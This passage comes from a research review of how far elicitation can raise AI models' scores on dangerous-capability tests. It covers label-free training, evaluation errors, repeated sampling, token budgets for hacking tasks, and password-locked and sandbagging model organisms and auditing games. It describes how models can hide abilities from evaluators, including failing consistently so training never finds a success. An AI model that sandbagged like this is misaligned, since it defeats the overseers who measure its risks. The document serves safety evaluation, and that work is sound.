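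Dangerous tasks differ in how easily an attacker can get an outside check on the model's answers. An attacker who wants a model to write exploits can set up a target machine and see which attempts take it over. This check costs little, so the collapses and false majorities described above give hardly any protection against this kind of training. A ceiling for hacking therefore has to allow for reinforcement learning with real feedback. Checking a step in making a pathogen takes laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. An attacker would mostly have to rely on intrinsic rewards there, and these only slightly improved performance on graduate-level science questions in the TTRL experiments.

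## How much of the gain a careful evaluator would already have seen

Label-free training breaks a ceiling only if it raises a model's performance above what the evaluator had already brought out by other means. The experiments described so far mostly measure the difference between a model's scores before and after training. That difference can be large because training improved the model or because a careless test of the starting model gave it too low a score.

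### Starting scores that were too low

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of which used confidence rewards. They compared each score with the model's published score from its developer or a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. The likely causes were an unsuitable temperature, a tight token limit, a prompt with no examples of the expected format, and a marking program that missed correct answers.

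One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards. Rewards based on true answers raised its MATH-500 score by 28.8 points, majority votes by 26.5 and random rewards by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues reported 64.3% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, the majority-vote gain is only about 11 points. Zuo and colleagues reported a 37-point gain for this model on the same test using TTRL, their majority-vote method. The same correction would reduce that gain to 19 points.

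These corrections may go too far, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models, whose scores might also have risen on a better test. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran released models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with the same marking program and 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3, a small model, fell from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%. Several others moved by less than two points, and a few scored higher than their developers had reported.

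They also found signs that some models had memorised the test. Shown only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. A Llama model correctly answered 3% of the MATH-500 problems. Some of the large MATH-500 gains on Qwen models may therefore come from better recall of familiar problems. That would not help anyone write a new exploit, but it might help with a biology test that mostly asks for facts.

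A model can also raise its score by leaving fewer questions blank. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, and a reasoning-trained model of the same size left 103. On the questions both attempted, the instruct model was right 12.5% of the time and the reasoning model 10.0%. An evaluator can remove most of this effect by requiring an answer to every question.

### The same answer in a different place

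Marking programs usually look for an answer in a particular format, such as a letter in a typeset box. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters on multiple-choice tests, using models trained on mathematics with true answers. In one example, the starting model gives its final answer, B, in plain text, and the trained model puts the B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a program that reads only boxes marks the starting model wrong.

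Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts an answer in either form. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on three general-knowledge and science tests was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the tolerant one. About 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when other language models served as independent readers, and 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

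Format explained almost none of the gain on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already put their answers in boxes, or for a pair of larger, 32-billion-parameter models on the multiple-choice tests. Lyu also applied some of the marking programs to tests they were not written for, so the 82% is not a correction to any published score. But multiple-choice questions are common in biology evaluations, and an evaluator who keeps the raw outputs can check for the effect by marking them again with a second program, without drawing new samples.

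### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) breaks down the gains in more detail by comparing 20 released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the thinking models they started from. Developers trained all 20 by reinforcement learning with true answers, so none is an example of label-free training. Each model wrote eight answers to each physics and mathematics problem, under several token limits.

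An answer counts only if the model finishes it within the limit and gets it right, so

pass@1 = (share of answers finished) × (share of finished answers that are right)

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 50% of those right, for a score of 30%. After training it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Yang credits 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 points of the gain to finishing and 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points to reliability.

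Reach is a separate part of the gain that comes from problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Since a model can fail eight times by bad luck on a problem it sometimes solves, Yang subtracts the starting model's score on problems where the trained model failed in the same way.

The table gives the average change on physics problems, in percentage points, at the token limit each developer used in training.

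| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Sixteen whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores, in either direction. Giving the starting models more tokens recovers most of that without training. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models solved 68% of them and the starting models 44%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models solved 80%. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens, compared with 65% for the trained models.

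Where the starting model had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability, which rose in all 16 cases. Training seems to have made the models better at using steps the starting model could already produce. Yang had a language model compare right and wrong answers to 40 problems that the starting model solved only sometimes. In 12 problems, the answers differed only in form or in how the program marked them. In the other 28, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's other attempts.

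Reach averaged 0.3 points on physics and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that the trained model alone had solved, only five held up as real differences. When Yang drew 56 more samples from four of the starting models for each of 121 such problems, those models solved 87 of them.

The definition of reach is strict because it leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gain at the training limit. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. If these problems counted as new, the reach of one model, ProRL v2, would be 6.7 points. The models with at least 7 billion parameters also tended to show more reach than the smaller ones. Answer format explained part of this difference,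 and Yang leaves open whether the rest grows with scale.

### From true answers to none

Yang's result applies fairly directly to reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward, because the training works the same way and only the reward is worse. A correct response that appears once in 64 attempts is rewarded when training uses true answers, but training on a majority vote makes that response less likely. If training on true answers rarely gets a model to solve new problems, training on an intrinsic reward should do so even more rarely.

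The argument is weaker for simple self-distillation (SSD), which uses no reward and trains the model to sample more evenly among promising branches. SSD could therefore produce solutions that a reward for the most common answer would suppress. Also, all 20 of Yang's comparisons started from thinking models, while label-free training has produced its largest gains on base and instruct models.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers to mathematics problems, keeping only answers that matched the majority of eight samples. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the correct answers as the filter, and again with answers written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. They tested the models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. On 22 of these, the starting model had succeeded at most five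 times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training data | Change in accuracy, by run | Rarely solved problems that improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, true-answer filter | +1.8 | 2 |
| Larger model's answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Training on true answers worked about as well as training on majority votes, and neither came close to training with a stronger teacher. After majority-vote training, the model also lost the ability to solve 88 problems in a separate set of 1,163 of medium difficulty, while chance alone would account for about eight such losses.

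Xu and colleagues trained for only about 270 steps on one model, so longer training might do more. On the ten problems the starting model never solved, the difference between the teacher and the majority vote could be due to chance.

Their method also shows how evaluators can mistake chance successes for gains from training. Several studies call a problem newly solved if the starting model failed every time and the trained model succeeded at least once. By that rule, the starting model compared with itself "newly solved" 7 of the 25 problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. This can happen because 128 straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%.

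*StudyBench* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that learn from textbooks. Qwen3-8B was trained with several self-improvement methods, including label-free reinforcement learning, and then tested on problems harder than any in the books. Guidance drawn from the textbooks still helped a great deal when added to the prompt, so the trained model could not draw on that knowledge unaided. An evaluator could add such guidance to the prompt without training the model.

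### The dispute over many attempts

An attacker could make far more than Yang's eight attempts per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, allowed up to 128 attempts on some tests and 1,024 on others. They also studied models that developers had trained with true answers. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

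Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made known solutions more likely and lost some rarer ones, whereas imitating a stronger teacher can add solutions that the model did not have. Luck is a poor explanation for the right answers that the starting model reached over many attempts. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. Luck is an even poorer explanation for programming problems, where a guess would have to pass every test.

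The main challenge to this view comes from longer training. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a model with true rewards for an unusually long time and periodically reset its reference model. ProRL reports that the trained model found solutions the starting model could not reach by sampling, with the largest gains where the starting model was weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its starting model.

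Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps. Under the strict definition, it reliably solved at most three physics problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Across the models with known training lengths, training length had almost no relation to reach. But ProRL v2 accounts for two of the five discoveries that held up, and its reach changes more than any other model's under the looser definition. Long training may well widen the range of problems a model can solve, though so far only by a small amount outside its main training domain.

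This would be hard to reproduce with label-free training. In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable majority-vote settings, because the reward stopped tracking the right answers.

With an outside checker, self-training can continue for longer, and the results are mixed. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the trained model scored higher than its starting model at eight attempts (53% to 46%) but lower at 64 (61.5% to 68%). *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found no such reversal. Three rounds of training on programs that had passed a strict check raised the share of 25 tasks solved within 32 attempts from 84% to 100%. But 32 attempts may be too few to show a reversal, and once the trained model solves every task, its starting model can at best match it.

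### Sharpening without training

If training mostly makes likely responses likelier, a sampling procedure might do the same to an unchanged model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, built one, the power sampling mentioned earlier. It aims to draw whole responses with their probabilities raised to a power α, and works as follows:

1. Write the next block of the response in the ordinary way.
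2. Pick a random position in everything written so far, and rewrite the text from that point to the end of the block.
3. Compare the probabilities of the two versions and decide which to keep.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then go on to the next block.

If the rewrites are ordinary samples at temperature 1, a more probable rewrite always replaces the old text. A less probable one replaces it with a chance equal to the rewrite's probability divided by the old text's, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, a rewrite half as probable as the old text is accepted one time in eight. Accepting some less probable rewrites keeps the procedure from settling too early on a mediocre response.

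Karan and Du tried this on two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-3.5-mini. On MATH-500, the models' single answers were nearly as accurate as those of models trained by reinforcement learning with true answers. On HumanEval, a programming test outside that training, they were more accurate. Their answers also stayed more varied, so they did better over several attempts than the models trained by reinforcement learning. The method required no checker, training questions or change to the weights.

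The procedure requires extra computation for every answer. Suppose a response has 3,000 tokens in 15 blocks of 200, with ten rewrites per block. An average rewrite covers half of the text so far, so the procedure generates about 120,000 tokens of rewrites, 40 times the length of the response. For a fixed block size, the number of rewritten tokens grows with the square of the response's length. Later work tries to reduce this computation; for example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide where it resamples.

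An evaluator with access to token probabilities can therefore estimate what likelihood-based sharpening would achieve before anyone trains the model. The estimate is easiest to make for questions that end in a written answer. For an agent that runs commands, rewriting an earlier step means restoring the computer to its earlier state, which may be possible in a test environment but will not be on a real target.

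### Five attempts compared with one

SSD's gains on programming problems remained after a search over temperatures, but repeated sampling is a harder comparison. Qwen3-30B-Instruct solves 55.3% of LiveCodeBench v6 in one attempt after SSD, compared with 53.5% in five attempts before it. The table shows the same comparison for all six models, using scores reported by Zhang and colleagues at Apple.

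| Model | Untrained, five attempts | After SSD, one attempt | After SSD, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 53.5 | 55.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.0 | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.0 | 16.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.5 | 57.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76.7 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.1 | 74.4 | 88.0 |

If an evaluator had reported pass@5 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct before training, the figure would have been less than two points below the trained model's one-attempt score. But someone with the trained model can also make five attempts, and would then score 18 points above the evaluator's figure. This five-attempt gap is 16 points for the smaller Qwen instruct model and between one and four points for the other four models, so for those four, SSD would have added little to the reported pass@5.

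Tuning the temperature closes only a little of the gap. On the hard problems, the trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct leads the untrained model by 23.0 points at five attempts, and by 19.4 when the untrained model uses its best temperature. More attempts might close the rest. Going from one attempt to five raises the untrained model's overall score by 11 points. If every further fivefold increase added as much, the score would reach 71.6% at about 70 attempts. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues drew only ten samples per problem, but an evaluator could test it without training the model.

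To set a ceiling, an evaluator therefore has to match the number of attempts an attacker could make. A pass@5 score from the untrained model accounts for only one attempt with the trained model, not five.

### When repeated sampling can stand in for training

An attacker who relies on repeated sampling has to recognise the successful attempt and also survive the failures before it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the effort with probability f. The effort might end because the user mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, or because a defender notices the intrusion and blocks it. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

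p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The table compares a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with one that training has raised to 20%.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Untrained, p = 5% | Trained, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% |

When an attacker loses little from a failed attempt, as when testing exploits on a private target machine, repeated sampling provides most of the benefit of training. Against a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and a novice following laboratory advice may need weeks to discover that it was wrong. In these cases, a higher success rate on the first attempt matters much more, and repeated sampling is a poor substitute for training.

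Repeated sampling can be a good substitute for training for an evaluator, who has an answer key or a test network that resets after each run. In the earlier example of a 30-step attack, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 21% of runs. If training raised the per-step rate to 98%, the attack would succeed in 55% of runs. An attacker with only one try would get the full benefit, but an evaluator who had run the untrained model five times in simulation would already have reported a pass@5 of about 70%. For questions with short answers, a majority vote can serve the same purpose. In the earlier example, training raised a score from 36% to 60%, which a majority vote had already reached.

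This doesn't work when success is too rare to see, as it was in that example at 80% per step. Ten failures in a row would look the same whether the model was a few percentage points per step away from a working attack or had no chance. The evaluator would have to score the steps separately to tell these cases apart.

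## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

If better elicitation raises an ordinary model's score from 20% to 50%, the evaluator still can't tell whether 50% is the model's limit. Some researchers avoid this problem by building test models whose full ability they already know. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly, and keep a way to switch the full ability back on. If the model scores 20% normally and 60% with the ability switched on, a method that raises its score to 50% has recovered three-quarters of what was hidden.

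These models also stand in for models that sandbag, or perform below their real ability on a test. An evaluator testing a sandbagging model could set the ceiling far too low.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach. A password-locked model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password. They mostly used models with 7 billion parameters, on four realistic tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the bugs in faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

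Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. When answers were long, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

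One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Training on demonstrations from one subject also usually restored performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were much less useful. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their real ability, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations that fine-tune on an earlier model's answers, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.

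### With a checker but no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues used several kinds of reinforcement learning to test the case where nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In the simplest, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance at programming and at explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that the locked model produced few correct solutions to reward.

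A few good answers can be enough to recover a hidden ability. Suppose 1% of a locked model's answers come from its full ability, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest come from the weak imitation, which is right 20% of the time. Each round of training only on correct answers multiplies the odds of using the full ability by four. Over five rounds, the share of answers that come from the full ability rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and then 91%.

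At the start, a batch of 640 answers would include about six from the full ability. If the share were one in a million, a batch would almost never include any, so training could reward only the imitation's lucky guesses. In a talk on the project, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers likewise said that unlocking works poorly when the model gives little signal.

### Sturdier locks

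In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* extended these tests to circuit-broken models, whose locks also change the model's internal representations and are meant to be harder to undo. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden abilities, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

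A later test of the same models was less encouraging. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on locked versions of Mistral. The table gives accuracy in percent. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
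|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training on selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but on the circuit-broken base model it worked worse. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have badly underestimated some of the models.

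Using too few demonstrations may explain the poor fine-tuning results. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison, and all their benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for tests of that kind. The models probably still had the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that overwrites part of a model's internal activity while it runs. On the password-locked Mistral models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 94% of the hidden gap in the base version and 99% in the instruct version, but it recovered only 44% on a Gemma model.

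### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether auditors could find hidden abilities without knowing where to look. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, trying different prompts and monitoring the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, and the only model they would have cleared for release was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

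Training was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying sandbagging models. For each task, the auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest. One such solution restored full performance on its task in every sandbagging model, counting the tests that the researchers ran after the game.

In one case, training raised a sandbagger's score well past its password score, which had therefore underestimated what the weights could do. The sandbagger scored 28% on a set of hacking exercises without its password and 41% with it, but training on one demonstration added about 35 points. The model it was made from had scored 56%, so locking had probably damaged some of its ability, and training may have repaired the damage.

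The same training also improved models that were hiding nothing. One gained 10 points on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, and the auditors still suspected it of sandbagging. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and a model could copy winning moves it had seen. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator can set a ceiling without knowing why the earlier score was too low, but has to check that the gain isn't just memorisation.

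How well the training carried over to other tasks depended on the model. One sandbagging model underperformed on many tasks, and a single science demonstration raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. The other underperformed only on hacking, and demonstrations of other tasks recovered almost none of that ability. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered no hidden ability in either, although earlier studies had succeeded with training data closer to the tests. A helpful-only variant may therefore still have a hidden ability, and training on harmless tasks may not reveal it.

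### Training a locked model on its own answers

All the successful training in these experiments used correct demonstrations or a checker. No published experiment appears to have trained a locked model on its own unchecked answers, so the likely result has to be inferred from theory and similar experiments.

Without the password, a locked model imitates a weaker one, so sharpening should make that imitation more consistent. In the example where 1% of answers come from the full ability, training on every raw answer sampled at temperature 1 would leave that share at 1% on average.

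A majority vote could do better or worse, depending on how often it is right. Suppose that on some questions the imitation's most common answer is correct, and that the imitation gives it 20% of the time and the full ability 80%. Training on answers that match the vote then multiplies the odds of using the full ability by four, just as a checker would. On the other questions, the imitation's most common answer is wrong, and the imitation gives it 40% of the time but the full ability only 5%. Training on those questions divides the odds by eight. If the model switches its full ability on or off for all questions together, training makes it use that ability more often overall when the vote is right on more than about 37% of them.

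Self-training can therefore strengthen an ability that the model shows unreliably, but it probably cannot bring out one that the model never shows. If the full ability never appears among the samples, neither a vote nor a confidence reward can favour it. This is the most extreme case of the coverage problem. Even Huang and colleagues' exploring algorithm would not solve it, because a locked model without the password rates the weak model's response highest.

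Whether an ability counts as unshown also depends on the method used to elicit it. Wen and colleagues' label-free method, in which the model predicts each label from many others, brought out knowledge that a prompt alone often missed. Five examples in the prompt also raised the scores of the password-locked Mistral models, though those examples included correct answers. A method like Wen and colleagues' might bring out some hidden abilities that training on sampled answers would not.

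In the experiment closest to self-training, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from the same weak models that they imitate when locked. This was a sanity check and should have made no difference, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain appeared when the models trained on a few answers for very many passes, and it was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations. On MMLU, it went away when the researchers built the lock differently.

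The training may just have disturbed the lock, which even random changes to the weights can do. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters. This restored the model's full performance in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. Noise contains no information about the task, so the improvement must have come from disrupting whatever was suppressing the model's performance.

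Adding noise was less effective on the auditing game's models. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the best noise level raised scores by an average of 9% relative to the starting score, compared with 4% on tasks where they were not. Choosing the best level also requires an answer key.

Self-training changes the weights too, so it might weaken a fragile lock even if the samples contain no good answers. Test-time reinforcement learning makes dozens of passes over a few questions, which looks more like the experiment in which weak answers helped. Simple self-distillation seems less likely to have this effect because it makes few passes over many varied answers.

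### How planted locks differ from natural ones

Planted locks may be unusually easy to undo. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes tests on three models with two kinds of lock. The experimenters saved a model's internal activity while it processed a password, then inserted that activity into later runs. A wrong password restored the ability as fully as the right one, and part of a password restored some of it. The models had evidently learned only a loose rule about what a password looks like.

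Locks that form earlier in training may be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on an artificial task, locking some from the start and others only after they had learned it. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, though they still needed few.

The way researchers prepare these models also makes the hidden abilities easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained a model to do a task well just before locking it, so the ability was probably still easy to elicit. They also trained the weak models to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning some correct attempts to reward. According to the slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a real model might not exhibit a hidden ability at all. Taylor and colleagues add that a model could deliberately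 fail so consistently that reinforcement learning never has a good attempt to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation, where the ability isn't hidden and the evaluator just hasn't found a good way to bring it out. Good answers may then be less salient to the model, and recovering them may take many more demonstrations. Most of the gains from label-free training described so far come from reducing ordinary under-elicitation.

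A password also unlocks only what the model can already do with the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore don't treat these tests as a guide to the harm a model could do with tools or further training, which can both expand its abilities. Even a method that recovers everything behind a password could miss abilities that someone with the weights could add.

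## How far scores on dangerous-capability tests have moved with more effort

Nobody knows how much hidden ability an ordinary model has, unlike a model in which researchers have locked an ability behind a password. The best guide is how far scores have risen when people tried harder. None of the label-free experiments described so far used a dangerous-capability test. The evidence on such tests comes from better tools, longer runs and training with correct answers, and it gives a rough idea of how much room there is for label-free training to raise scores.

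### Early estimates in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as web browsing, better prompts and fine-tuning. Because the results for each technique came from different benchmarks, the paper compares them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

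One of their examples concerns a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. Training this checker on feedback about each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times more training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times more compute

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000. In the technique closest to self-training, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and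 the models trained on the correct ones. This cost about 0.04% of the original training.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. Their formula gave a gain of more than a million for one mathematics benchmark, which shows that the logarithmic rule can break down. A large gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as capable in general as one with that much more training.

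An early experiment found a much smaller gain for a model that already had good post-training. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave versions of GPT-4 a mixed set of 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The pretrained model succeeded on 5%, and the June 2023 version, which had OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a reward model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

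METR compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this step was equivalent to about ten times more training compute. METR's own 8-point gain would correspond to about a doubling of training compute by the same logarithmic rule.

The experiments on label-free training show a similar pattern, with large gains for base models and smaller ones for models that already have competent post-training. But METR's tasks were not a dangerous-capability suite, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

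### Longer runs

For recent models, scores on hacking tests depend heavily on how many tokens testers let the agent read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60.

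Each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of points. If a model gains 4 points per doubling, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17 points. Another 17 points would take a billion tokens, or about $200 a run at the same price per token. Scores can therefore still rise past 50 million tokens, but further gains become expensive. Prices also fall, so an evaluation that stops there may understate the performance people can afford a year later.

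The pattern also holds for longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on AISI's shorter hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

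Developers often state safety margins in months of AI progress, and that sevenfold rise can be converted to the same unit. AISI had estimated from runs of 2.5 million tokens that horizons double every 4.7 months. A factor of seven is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. AISI also found that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the higher limit, and at that pace the same rise would take about eight months. An evaluator who stops the runs early could therefore miss about eight to 13 months of progress.

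Gains on ordinary software tasks have been smaller. METR (2026) found that running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' own coding-agent programs, Claude Code and Codex, gave time horizons not significantly different from those measured with METR's simpler programs. Raising Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. METR tested only two models and describes its adaptation of both programs as rough, but the results show that more elicitation effort doesn't always raise a score.

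In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the benefit across subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five non-hacking benchmarks, with limits well above those typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Limit tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
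| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gap depends on the token limit at which the comparison starts. TerminalBench scores rise little here because the benchmark's typical limit is already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The hacking tasks also had the highest limit of all the short tasks, 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested on them were still improving at that limit.

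### Feedback and retries

Longer runs help partly because an agent can try again. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked, and told them either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reported gains imply that scores rose from about 24% to 50% when models were told whether they were right, but only to 33% when they were not.

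Even the 33% is a lenient measure, because the scoring counts a question as solved if any of the submissions is right. A user without an answer key would still have to choose among them.

When an agent can see its failures, retries can matter more than training. In the earlier example of a 30-step attack, each step succeeds 80% of the time, so the whole attack works about once in 800 runs. If the agent notices each failure and can try every step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the attack works in 79% of runs. Without retries, training that raised each step's success rate from 80% to 90% would make the attack work in only 4% of runs. Evaluators who allow long runs with visible feedback therefore already get much of the improvement that a more reliable model would bring.

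As with repeated sampling, this breaks down when a failure is hard to notice or ends the attempt.

### The gaps on one scale

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains from different starting scores. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the number of successes, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth. Comparing the odds of success, p/(1 − p), is fairer.

| Change | Test | Success rate | Odds multiplied by |
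|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent program for GPT-4 Turbo | Memory-overflow vulnerabilities | 5% → 71% | 47 |
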